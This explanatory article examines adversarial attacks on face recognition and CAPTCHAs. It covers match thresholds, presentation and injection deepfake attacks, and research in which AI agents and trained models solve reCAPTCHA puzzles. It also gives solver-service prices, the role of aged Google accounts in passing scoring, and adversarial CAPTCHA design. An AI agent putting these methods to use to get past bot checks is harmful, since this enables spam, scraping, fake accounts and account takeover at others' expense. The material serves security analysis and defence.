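# The severity of adversarial attacks in different applications: CAPTCHAs and facial recognition

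## Adversarial examples and the checks they are used against

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or constructed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known examples are photographs with tiny pixel changes that make an image classifier name the wrong object, but researchers have also built adversarial sound, text and computer code. These inputs matter for security because many organisations use automated checks to decide who gets access. A CAPTCHA is a website test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A face recognition system compares a face with stored faces to unlock a phone, open a bank account or look for a suspect. Defeating one of these checks may let a bot post spam or give a stranger control of someone's savings, even though the attacks can be technically similar.

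The idea is older than modern neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces its early history to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and co-authors and, independently, Battista Biggio and co-authors found an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples".

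### The usual formula

Write x for the original input, f for the model and δ for the attacker's change. The attacker looks for a δ that satisfies two conditions:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε  and  f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, often measured as the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the limit on that size. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer t, such as another person's name, the second condition becomes f(x + δ) = t.

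Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. This definition is broader than the formula because the input need not have begun as a normal picture, and the change need not be small.

A linear classifier shows how small changes to an input can add up. Suppose a check takes four measurements, multiplies each by a weight, and accepts the input if the total is above zero. The weights are (2, −1, 3, −2) and the input is (0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6). The total is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the check rejects the input. An attacker who can change each measurement by at most ε = 0.05 does best by raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, which gives (0.55, 0.55, 0.25, 0.55). The new total is 1.1 − 0.55 + 0.75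 − 1.1 = 0.2, so the check accepts the altered input.

The total rose by 0.4, which is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes (0.05 × 8). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write this gain as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Images are so vulnerable because n is large. With 10,000 pixels and the same average weight size of 2, a change of only 0.001 per pixel moves the total by 20. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

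An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues with a simple linear model supports this. The model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. After they shifted each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, it got 99% wrong, although people could still read the digits easily. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work using the network's gradient (how the error responds to each pixel) instead of the weights. They changed one large network's label for a photograph by shifting pixels by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

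Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internals, and NIST calls an attack with this access a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, and either queries the system many times or builds the adversarial example on a different model and hopes that it also fools the target. Outsiders attacking a commercial face recognition system usually have only black-box access.

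### How a face system reaches a decision

A face recognition system does not compare photographs pixel by pixel. A neural network turns each photograph into a vector, a list of numbers that engineers call a template or embedding, and training pushes photographs of one person towards similar vectors. A common measure of likeness between vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

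In two dimensions, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) have a similarity of 0.6. A system with a threshold of 0.9 would match the first pair and reject the second. Real templates are far longer vectors, but the decision works the same way, so an attacker only needs to move the similarity across the threshold. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) defines a successful impersonation as a similarity to the target above the threshold. With the recognition model FaceNet, an adversarial patch raised that similarity from 18% to 48%.

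Systems use this comparison in two ways. Verification compares a face with one enrolled face to confirm a claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner looks at it. Identification compares a face with many stored faces to find out whose it is. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that identification is harder because, when a person isn't in the database, the algorithm must produce low scores against everyone who is, and each extra entry adds another chance of a mistake.

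Both uses can produce two kinds of error. The false match rate, which many papers call the false accept rate, is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. For searches, NIST uses parallel rates counted per search instead of per pair. For a given algorithm, raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

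*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports measurements by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. In 2022, 401 participants walked repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff. The laboratory later ran the video through the Corsight software against a watchlist of 180,000 faces, once with the participants' own photographs on the list and once without them.

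| Threshold | Correct recognitions, participants on the list | False alerts, participants not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% |

The zero in the last row is based on about 4,000 walks, so the true rate could still be several in ten thousand. The laboratory expects a list a tenth as long to produce about a tenth of the false alerts.

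Choosing a row of such a table is a disputed policy decision. British police also search a database of some 19 million custody photographs. After tests found that this system suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, police chiefs ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the share of searches returning possible matches then fell from 56% to 14%, and that the chiefs reversed the order the next month after forces complained of losing leads. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of later tests gives a reason to prefer the lower threshold. At the setting police used, the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of searches where the database held that person's picture, though it also wrongly included some groups more often in certain circumstances.

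The threshold that gives a particular false match rate differs between recognition models. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026), the model ArcFace accepts two faces as the same person when the distance between them is below 0.76, for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The threshold falls to 0.69 for 1 in 10,000 and 0.62 for 1 in 100,000. AdaFace's thresholds for the first two rates are 0.80 and 0.75. Experimenters also choose very different false match rates. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), a study of tools that alter photographs to protect people from recognition, calibrates each model to a rate of 1 in 100. An attack that works at that rate may fail at a bank that has set its system to 1 in 100,000, so a bank can learn very little from a success rate quoted without its threshold.

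A strict match threshold gives limited protection against deliberate attacks, because testers measure false match rates on people who are not trying to deceive the system. A rate of 1 in 100,000 measures how often two people match by chance, and an attacker may succeed more often. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) describes constructed faces that look unlike the target to a person but still score above a high-security threshold, in some cases higher than two genuine photographs of the same person.

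Attackers also want different errors. Impersonation needs a false match, where the system accepts the attacker as another person, while dodging needs a false non-match, where it fails to recognise the person in front of it. A bank can make impersonation harder by raising its match threshold, but this inconveniences some customers. A police force that does the same wrongly flags fewer innocent passers-by, but makes dodging easier for anyone on the watchlist.

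### Three ways past a check

People often use "adversarial attack" for three things that work differently. In the strict sense, it means an attack that causes the recognition model itself to make an error. NIST lists a pair of printed eyeglass frames among the first physical examples. The pattern on the frames made face recognition systems fail to identify the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else. A person nearby would see the same individual in odd glasses.

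A CAPTCHA solver is a program that passes the test by answering correctly, for example by picking the squares of a picture that contain a bus. The CAPTCHA fails because it is no longer true that only a person could answer. The solver falls outside the definition of an adversarial example that Gilmer and colleagues use, because the website marks the answer accurately and no model makes a mistake.

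A deepfake is a generated or manipulated image or video, here one that shows a convincing false face. A facial recogniser may be working correctly when it reports a strong match for a deepfake, because the fake closely resembles the account holder. But a match doesn't show that the account holder is in front of the camera. A liveness check tests this by looking for signs that the camera is seeing a real person who is present.

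A false face can reach the system in two ways. In a presentation attack, someone shows a photo, mask or screen to a real camera. In an injection attack, someone replaces the camera's feed with prepared or generated video. NIST's *Glossary* for its digital identity guidelines defines the two separately. A detector that looks for the edge of a mask or the glare of a screen can't catch an injection attack if no such object was filmed. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) reports on a conference session where testing specialists Stephanie Schuckers and Chris Allgrove explained why defenders often have to treat the two attacks separately. Allgrove said injection can happen in the camera feed, inside the app or device, or between the app and the remote service that makes the decision. Schuckers described a countermeasure that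 displays shapes in random order on the user's screen and looks for their reflections in the eye. An attacker would have to generate matching reflections in real time, without knowing which shape comes next.

The categories overlap in some cases. A deepfake that passes an automated liveness check is an adversarial example under the broad definition, because someone built it to deceive the liveness model and the model got it wrong. The distinction is still useful for identifying where the fault lies. Retraining a face recogniser to resist patterned glasses does nothing about injected video, and neither that retraining nor a defence against injected video affects a program that can read a CAPTCHA.

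For the organisation running the check, an adversarial example may have the same result as another kind of attack. Some online services might ask each new customer to pass a CAPTCHA and then take a selfie for comparison with an identity document. A solver gets a program past the CAPTCHA. At the selfie, a fraudster might wear a pattern that shifts the face vector towards the victim's, or inject a generated video of the victim. Either way, the service opens an account for the wrong person and the victim has the same trouble with the bank, even though the recogniser works as designed when it matches the video.

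### From a wrong output to a real harm

Showing that a model makes an error does not show that anyone would exploit it. Gilmer and colleagues made this criticism of their own field. They found well over fifty papers on defences that used much the same rules: the attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change it by no more than a small amount, ε, and wins if the model misclassifies the result. Many of these papers cited security as their motive, but Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real product whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original.

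They give the example of subtly altered stop signs, which researchers had proposed as a danger to self-driving cars, and note that a vandal can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. They also consider an impostor at a guarded door, who would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which might fool both the guard and the camera, to patterned glasses that fool only the camera. Without a guard, the impostor doesn't need to be subtle. The same applies to a remote identity check, where the applicant may be alone with a phone.

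Research under the small-ε rules can overstate a danger when attackers have easier methods, and it can understate one because real attackers are not bound by ε. Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading defence for handwritten digits that had not been broken under its own rules. They let the attacker repaint the background while leaving the digit legible, and the defended model failed every time. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model makes an error. Suppose a face system has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and a fraudster can try 1,000 unrelated faces against one account. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%.

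Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, partly dissented in the same paper. Goodfellow argued that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them between models, and that adversarial perturbations do well on all three counts. Goodfellow also defended small-ε work as basic research. The main complaint still stands despite this disagreement, and some later work addresses it. *Breaking High Confidence*, for example, compares attacks under a limit of 100 queries and at thresholds meant for high-stakes use.

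A concrete setting matters because one and the same error can be a gift or an injury. NIST gives the example of a casino that uses face recognition to spot big spenders. A guest whom the system wrongly matches may receive free hospitality at the casino's expense. Under live surveillance, the same mistake can get a visitor thrown out of a sports arena, or even detained. Five questions describe the setting closely enough to judge how severe an attack is:

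1. What does passing the check give access to? The same CAPTCHA may guard a comment form or a sale of scarce tickets, and its difficulty reveals nothing about the value of what lies behind it.

2. What does one success cost, and how often can the attacker repeat it? A program can answer CAPTCHAs all day at little expense. A custom-made mask takes money and skill and serves for one target, which may still pay if the target is a well-filled account.

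3. Who bears the loss? In another of NIST's examples, a person whom a country has refused a visa applies again under a new name. If the face search misses the old record, the applicant gains and the country carries the risk. The organisation that sets the threshold may lose nothing when it fails.

4. Can it be undone? A website can delete spam. A bank can sometimes recover a transfer, if someone notices in time. Nobody can give back a night in a cell.

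5. What other check remains? In a police investigation trained staff review the candidates that a search returns, whereas an automatic gate usually acts alone. A second check helps only against attacks that do not defeat it as well. A human reviewer would probably stop at the patterned glasses, but a good deepfake may deceive the reviewer too.

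## Google's reCAPTCHA: what a program gains by passing it

reCAPTCHA is a Google service that tries to tell people from programs before a website lets them sign up, log in or post. It dominates its field. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, searched the landing pages of about 350,000 much-visited websites for four such services and found one on 35,786 of them. Of these sites, 92% used reCAPTCHA. The true number of protected sites is higher, because most put their CAPTCHA on an inner page such as a sign-up form.

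Google runs two versions of reCAPTCHA. Version 2 shows a box labelled "I'm not a robot". A visitor whose browser Google already trusts gets through with one click, and anyone else gets a picture puzzle. Version 3 scores each session without showing the visitor anything, from 0.0 (very suspicious) to 1.0 (very likely a person). Each website sets the minimum score it accepts, which is 0.5 by default. Sites often show a version 2 puzzle when the score is too low, so the puzzles still matter even on sites where visitors seldom see them. Google has since made both versions part of Google Cloud Fraud Defense, but the check works as before.

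A program can pass reCAPTCHA by solving the puzzle or by presenting a browser session that earns a good score. In the second case, Google's scoring model misclassifies the program as a person, so the session is an adversarial example in the broad sense.

### The 2024 attack on the picture puzzles

*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) describes three types of puzzle. In the first, the visitor sees a grid of nine separate photographs and selects all that show a given object, such as stairs. In the second, a single photograph fills a grid of sixteen squares, and the visitor selects every square that contains part of an object, such as a motorcycle. The third type also has nine photographs, but a new one replaces each photograph the visitor clicks, and the visitor continues until no matches are left.

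For the nine-photograph puzzles, Plesner and colleagues trained YOLOv8, a freely available image-recognition model, on about 14,000 labelled pictures covering the 13 kinds of object used in reCAPTCHA. For the single-photograph puzzles, they used a ready-made version of YOLOv8 that outlines objects. This version could recognise only nine of the 13 kinds, so their bot skipped puzzles about the other four. The final version of the bot passed every time on Google's demonstration page, compared with the 68–71% success rate they reported for earlier solvers.

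That comparison overstates the newer bot's advantage, because its 100% is the share of sessions it passed, while the best-known earlier result, 70.78% in 2016, is accuracy on single puzzles. Within a session, the newer bot could try one puzzle after another until Google let it through. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) measured both rates in *Robot Visions*, using two free models on an ordinary laptop without training either on CAPTCHA pictures. The models solved 58% of nine-photograph puzzles and 43.5% of single-photograph puzzles, but the program passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions with a limit of 20 puzzles each.

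Part of the gap arises because Google accepts some near misses, such as a selection that includes the rider along with the motorcycle, that the researchers scored as wrong. Repeated tries explain more of it. If each try succeeds 43.5% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.565⁵, or about 94%.

The puzzle type still made some difference. Sessions with only nine-photograph puzzles succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 86–88% for sessions in which at least half the puzzles used a single photograph. This suggests that wrong answers contributed to the failures, although Sivakorn and Gottlieb blame Google's lasting suspicion of the browser instead.

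Plesner and colleagues also compared their bot with a person. The bot needed 2.71 puzzles per pass on average and the person 3.50, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the puzzles no longer separate people from bots, because they tested only one person, and a non-significant difference in a small sample does not establish that two groups are equal. Google also served the person mostly puzzles with replacement photographs and the bot mostly the other two types. The bot's success rate is better evidence for the conclusion.

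The more lasting finding is that the bot's success depended on more than solving the puzzles. When all its visits came from one network address, it passed about twenty times and then kept getting puzzles until the researchers stopped it at around 200. With changing addresses it completed 100 runs, but needed an average of 19.23 puzzles per pass. Imitating a person's mouse movements lowered the average to 8.38, and adding a real Google user's cookies and browsing history lowered it to 2.71. The bot's image recognition had not improved, so the last reduction must have come from the cookies and history that Google could see.

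Ousat and colleagues tested this more directly in 2026 by keeping the same AI agents and changing only the browser. Version 3 rejected two of these agents in all 20 attempts when they used a new Google account, and accepted them in at least 18 of 20 when they used an account with a long history of ordinary use. The agents typed and clicked no more like people with the older account. Google's shift from puzzles to scores therefore makes skill with pictures less important to an attacker and access to an account that looks regularly used more important.

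### Agents that can attempt any puzzle

Plesner's bot could recognize only 13 kinds of object, so a website could have defeated it by asking about any other kind. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presented a solver without that limit, called Halligan. It uses GPT-4o, a general model that handles both text and images, to turn a puzzle's instruction into a goal, then searches the possible clicks and drags for the one that best meets it. Without any training on CAPTCHAs, it solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types. According to the paper's website, over a quarter of its failures were near misses, such as a slider left a few pixels from the right place.

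Teoh and colleagues then enrolled Halligan as a worker at 2Captcha, a company that pays people to solve CAPTCHAs for customers. Over 30 days, Halligan solved 70.6% of the puzzles it had not seen before. Its rate on reCAPTCHA version 2 was 68.0%, according to *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026). Plesner's specialised bot did better there, but Halligan needed no labelled pictures and could also attempt other CAPTCHA designs.

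Researchers have since tested newer models on larger collections of puzzles. Most of these tests use agents, which are AI models that look at a screen and operate it by clicking, dragging and typing.

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces 27 kinds of puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for agents, such as finding the layer furthest back in a stack. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses ten families of more familiar puzzles. One version of its test requires only the right answer, while another also requires clicks and drags that fit the way a person would reach it. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on training, presenting 50,000 puzzles of 20 types and a small model taught to solve them. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies SolveBind, a program that directs an agent's steps and corrects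 them as it goes, to the behaviour-checked puzzles from *HLL*.

| Test | Month in 2026 | Share of puzzles solved by leading models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-Gen CAPTCHAs | February | GPT-5.2 5.9%, Gemini 3 Flash 3.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 3.0% | 98.8% |
| HLL, answer only | June | Claude Opus 4.6 90.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8%, GPT-5.4 70.0% | no figure |
| HLL, answer and behaviour | June | Gemini 3.1 Pro 45.0%, GPT-5.4 26.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 23.8% | no figure |
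| CaptchaArena | September | CaptchaAgent (the trained model) 71.7%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 69.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 55.6%, GPT-5.4 49.4% | 94.1% |
| SolveBind on HLL's behaviour-checked puzzles | October | GPT-5.5 80.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 75.6% | no figure |

The February result is the one that newer models are most likely to have overtaken, because it tested models from late 2025. It looks like a clear win for the defence partly because Liu and colleagues had discarded any kind of puzzle that Gemini 3 Flash solved at least 30% of the time in a trial run. This lowered that model's scores, and probably those of similar models. On puzzle types already in use, the same generation of models scored between 80% and 100%.

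Still, extra computing did not fix the agents' failures in the February test. GPT-5.2 cost about $3,122 to run, or more than $100 for each puzzle it solved. Letting Gemini 3 Flash reason more raised its score only from 0.6% to 3.2%. The agents often looked at the right part of the screen but then took the wrong action, such as pressing "submit" without dragging the puzzle piece.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour-checked score rose from 45.0% in June to 76.7% by October. The model was the same, so the gain came from the software around it. The two tests used slightly different sets of puzzles, but the October set included harder variants and more cluttered pages, so an easier test is unlikely to explain the gain. A newer model also helped. GPT-5.5 reached 66.7% with an older agent program called MobileAgent, although in 13 of 90 tasks that combination found the right answer and still failed the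 behaviour check. These checks ran in a simulator, and Song and colleagues did not test SolveBind against a commercial detector.

CaptchaArena is relevant to how much an attack costs. Zhang and colleagues started with an open model with nine billion parameters that solved 11.4% of the puzzles. Its main weakness was that it never submitted an answer in four out of five attempts. Training on 12,000 worked examples raised its score to 70.5%, and practice with automatic feedback added another 1.2 points. A model small enough for an attacker to own thus did slightly better than Gemini 3.5 Flash. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) similarly reports that trained models of 8 and 32 billion parameters slightly outperform Halligan on average across its own 26 types.

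However, the small model solved only 20.0% of Halligan's puzzles, which it had not trained on. A website that changes its puzzles can therefore still hinder a small specialised solver for a while. People also did much better than the models on some types of puzzle. They correctly added up the dice in a picture 83% of the time, while no model in CaptchaArena scored above 22.5% on that task. Claude Sonnet 4, the Claude model in that test, dates from May 2025, so its score of 55.6% is a poor guide to what current models can do. *COGNITION* (2025), which covers seven models and 18 types of puzzle, also describes a stable gap between the easy types and the hard ones.

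None of these benchmarks measures how often an agent gets past reCAPTCHA on a live website, where passing also depends on the browser's reputation. Sivakorn and Gottlieb came closest, with a solver that consisted only of written instructions to the model Claude Sonnet 5. It solved 95.5% of nine-photograph puzzles, taking 38 seconds on average, and 50.5% of single-photograph puzzles, taking 84 seconds on average. A reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes, and so many live sessions ran out of time that the researchers gave no success rate for them. Their free models took about a second per puzzle and did not run out of time.

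### The price of a pass

Attackers have never needed AI to pass a CAPTCHA, because companies have long sold solutions. The customer's program sends the company the details of the puzzle and gets back a token that the website accepts. By 2010, some companies charged as little as $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Ousat and colleagues list seven services with prices between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand in 2026, depending on the service and the kind of CAPTCHA. All seven returned a valid token in every one of 100 trials on reCAPTCHA version 2.

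Nobody outside these companies knows exactly how much of the work people still do. Ousat and colleagues suspect that answers returned within ten seconds are automated, and that those taking 40 seconds or more involve human workers or a real browser. Customers send the same request and pay much the same price either way, and AI has entered this market partly by replacing the companies' human workers.

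Suppose someone wants to open 100,000 accounts on a website that shows a version 2 puzzle at every sign-up. The table compares only the cost of passing the CAPTCHAs. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 include the cost of wrong answers and assume that one correct answer is enough for each sign-up.

| Way of passing | Cost for 100,000 sign-ups |
|---|---|
| Solver services | $10 to $500 |
| Halligan, at $2.40 per 100 solutions | $2,400 |
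| Claude Sonnet 5, nine-photograph puzzles | about $15,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, single-photograph puzzles | about $53,000 |
| Free models on the attacker's own computers | under 3 kWh of electricity for the models |

Frontier models are the most expensive way to pass reCAPTCHA, and at these prices no sensible spammer would use one. The free models cost less than the solver services, but they are slow. Counting failed sessions, Sivakorn and Gottlieb's program needed about 104 seconds per pass, so 100,000 sign-ups would take one laptop some 120 days, or 120 laptops a day. An attacker who already controls many machines may not mind this, but others may find it more convenient to pay a service $200.

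So AI has made a cheap thing cheaper. How much this matters depends on the value of what the attacker gets. Let v be the value of one successful sign-up, c the price of one attempt at the CAPTCHA, s the share of attempts that succeed, and k the other costs, such as an email address or a phone number. The attack pays when

v > c/s + k

If a service charges $2 per thousand CAPTCHAs and always succeeds, c/s is $0.002. The CAPTCHA then deters only people who expect to earn less than $0.002 per account after their other costs. Cutting c to zero lets those people in too, but makes little difference to someone whose accounts are worth a dollar each. For many kinds of abuse, k is larger than c/s, so a website may gain more protection from requiring a working phone number than from its CAPTCHA.

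Version 3 costs more to pass because many of the tokens that services return do not score high enough. The seven services succeeded 23% of the time on average. Three never succeeded, and the best succeeded 63% of the time. That service charges up to $3.00 per thousand, so 100,000 passes would take about 159,000 attempts and cost up to $476 if it charges for failures too, which is still cheap. An attacker who controls an established Google account does not need the service, and in experiments by Ousat and colleagues, using such an account added no measurable cost per attempt. Their trials were small, however, and do not show how many times a program could use one account before Google noticed. A campaign of 100,000 sign-ups would depend on that number.

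CAPTCHA designers have also tried to defend against automated solvers by making adversarial changes to the pictures. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* notes that the accuracy of Plesner's classifier fell to 0% on pictures changed this way. Some AI products also refuse such tasks. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, the AI browser Comet would not fill in the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication.

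### What lies behind the puzzle

Passing a CAPTCHA costs nearly the same whatever it protects, but the resulting harm varies. The table applies the five questions to four common uses of automated access.

| | Spam comments | Scraping | Ticket buying | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does passing give access to? | A place to post | Pages of data | A few scarce seats | An identity to use later |
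| What does one success cost, and how often can the attacker repeat it? | A fraction of a cent, without limit | A fraction of a cent, often for many pages | A fraction of a cent plus the ticket, until the sale ends | A fraction of a cent plus an email address or phone number |
| Who bears the loss? | Readers and moderators | The site, and the people whose data it holds | Fans who pay a reseller | Other users, who may lose money to a scam |
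| Can it be undone? | Yes, by deleting the post | No, the copy stays out there | Partly, if the seller cancels the order in time | The account can go, but earlier harm remains |
| What other check remains? | Spam filters | Limits on requests per visitor | Payment card, limits per buyer | Phone confirmation, later monitoring |

Spam best fits the popular idea that bypassing a CAPTCHA is a nuisance. Each message does little damage. The site suffers most of the harm and also chooses the defence, so it has good reason to choose about the right level of protection.

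The severity of scraping is harder to judge because it depends heavily on which data is copied. Copying public prices may only annoy a competitor, but copying personal profiles can expose people who weren't using the site at the time and have no control over its security. If the site later deletes the scraper's account, whoever ran the scraper still has the data.

A spammer needs to pass thousands of CAPTCHAs, but a ticket reseller may make hundreds of dollars from a handful of good seats, so no plausible solver price would deter the reseller. The CAPTCHA can at most slow the program down in the first minutes of a sale, so ticket sites also need limits per card or per buyer. The same is true of other scarce things that websites hand out, such as visa appointments, where a traveller who cannot get one may lose more than the price of a concert ticket. People have used CAPTCHA solving to try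 to get tickets for a Taylor Swift concert in Brazil and appointments on a Spanish visa site in China.

The damage from fake accounts comes later and elsewhere. An account can sit idle for months before someone uses it to praise a product, spread a rumour or cheat a buyer. Sivakorn and Gottlieb mention a related case in which programs register domain names in bulk. The registrar may lose nothing, even though criminals then use the names for phishing and for controlling infected computers.

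Customers of solving services target valuable sites as well as comment forms. Halligan's makers posed as a worker at 2Captcha and recorded which websites the puzzles came from. According to the website for *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, more than half of the sites that Arkose's puzzles came from ranked among the 500 most popular. Many of Amazon's puzzles came from government sites, and many of GeeTest's came from finance and cryptocurrency sites. The records are incomplete because some CAPTCHA services do not pass on the page's address. They also don't show what customers did on the sites.

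### Credential stuffing and 23andMe

Login pages are the strongest counterexample to the view that a CAPTCHA bypass is always minor. Many people use the same password on several websites. In credential stuffing, an attacker takes names and passwords stolen from one site and has a program try them on another. The program does not need to guess, because a reused password is correct on both sites. A CAPTCHA on the login page is meant to stop the program from trying millions of stolen passwords.

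The genetic-testing company 23andMe suffered such an attack between April and September 2023. It told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the attacker had got into 0.1% of its accounts, or about 14,000. Many customers had turned on a feature that shares their profiles with genetic relatives, so the attacker could use those accounts to collect data on about 6.9 million people. Depending on the customer, the data included names, birth years, ethnicity, family trees and health reports. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office fined the company £2.31 million in June 2025, after a joint investigation with Canada's privacy commissioner.

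The attack is evidence of how much harm automated logins can do, but it is not an established case of CAPTCHA bypass. When the Information Commissioner's Office announced the fine, it listed the company's failings: no compulsory second login step, insecure password rules, predictable usernames, weak controls on access to raw genetic data, and poor monitoring. The list did not include a missing or defeated CAPTCHA.

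There is better evidence that solvers are used in credential stuffing generally. Ousat and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 active groups in which 65% of attacks combined CAPTCHA-solving services with network addresses borrowed from households, and 85% of the organisations attacked had some form of bot detection. They also cite Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which found that 22% of confirmed breaches began with stolen credentials. That figure includes breaches that involved no CAPTCHA.

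A login attack looks quite different from spam on the five questions. Passing the CAPTCHA with a correct stolen password gives access to whatever the account holds. Customers bear the loss, and at 23andMe most of them were people whose own passwords the attacker did not have. Resetting passwords does not undo the theft of ancestry data, which customers cannot change. The outcome therefore depends on the defenses that remain after the CAPTCHA. A second login step, such as a code on the customer's phone, would have stopped most attempts with a correct stolen password, whether or not a program could solve the CAPTCHA.

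A CAPTCHA can nevertheless be more useful at a login than at a sign-up, because the attacker also pays for failed attempts. Suppose that one stolen password in a thousand works, every attempt brings up a puzzle, and a solver charges $2 per thousand puzzles. The CAPTCHA then adds $2 to the cost of each account entered, but only 0.2 cents to the cost of each fake account. Entering 14,000 accounts would cost an extra $28,000, which might deter someone who hopes to resell loyalty points. If the attacker gets data on 6.9 million people, however, that is only about 0.4 cents per person, and an attacker with free models and enough computers wouldn't need to pay a solver.

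## CAPTCHAs built from adversarial examples, and their cost to users

In an adversarial CAPTCHA, the website instead of the attacker makes the adversarial example, to fool the attacker's solver. If this works, a person recognises a dog in the picture while the solver labels it a snake, and the website can detect the program by its wrong answer.

Designers turned to adversarial examples because ordinary distortion had stopped working, and distorting the text further would have kept out more people than programs. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment, reported by Google in 2014, in which people read 33% of the most distorted text puzzles correctly and an AI system read 99.8%.

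The website has an advantage over most people who make adversarial examples because it does not need to hide its changes. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, added as much noise as they thought users would tolerate. But the website usually has to choose its changes without knowing which solver the attacker uses.

### How a website makes one

The website usually begins by choosing a wrong answer for the automated solver to give. Litman and Hajaj (2026), in *Cleaner Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, found that this choice greatly affects how much the picture must be altered. To make a model label a Shetland sheepdog as a sea lion, they needed 175 rounds of changes and noise that anyone would notice. The label "hognose snake" took 76 rounds at about a sixth of the noise setting. They therefore pick labels that the model already partly confuses with the right one, based on either its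 typical mistakes across a large set of pictures or its ranking of labels for that picture.

Next, the website computes the noise on a substitute model that it does control. A common method repeats this step:

x_new = x − α · sign(∇J(x, t))

Here x is the picture, t is the wrong label, J measures how far the substitute model's output is from t, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient ∇J, so a pixel with little effect on J changes by as much as one with a large effect.

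Litman and Hajaj use the size of each pixel's gradient as well as its sign. If three pixels have gradients of 0.8, −0.4 and 0.08, the usual method moves each of them by α, while theirs moves them by α, 0.5α and 0.1α. This often reduced the noise by 20–40%. But the concentrated noise was easier to filter out, so their final version spreads some of it back over the picture.

The website then relies on the noise transferring to the attacker's solver, as in a black-box attack. It can test this on several other models, with the clean-up filters an attacker might use. It also needs to check that people can still solve the puzzle. Litman and Hajaj report no test with people, and they count the rounds needed to fool a model instead of giving solvers' accuracy before and after. Their work makes adversarial pictures cleaner and quicker to produce, but the evidence on whether such pictures separate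 people from programs comes mostly from earlier experiments.

### Results with digits and photographs

Shi and colleagues began with CAPTCHAs made of four handwritten digits. A small neural network called LeNet solved 95.87% of them, and standard adversarial noise cut this to 0%. The researchers then smoothed the pictures and turned every pixel black or white. With one type of noise, LeNet's success rate returned to 94.15%. An attacker can discard everything except a digit's shape, because only the shape matters for recognizing it.

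Their improved method splits each picture into coarse and fine patterns and changes only the fine ones. This alters the edges of the digits in ways that filters cannot easily repair, but leaves the overall shapes readable. The researchers also made adversarial photographs, which did not need this step, and asked 125 volunteers to solve both kinds of CAPTCHA.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
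| Five solvers, four digits | 84–96% | about 0% |
| Best solver after clean-up, four digits | no figure | 38.5% |
| ResNet50, photographs altered using a different model | 63.8% | 0.1–26.2% |
| People, four digits | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| People, six digits | 87.2% | 82.2% |
| People, photographs | 80.0% | 79.2–81.6% |

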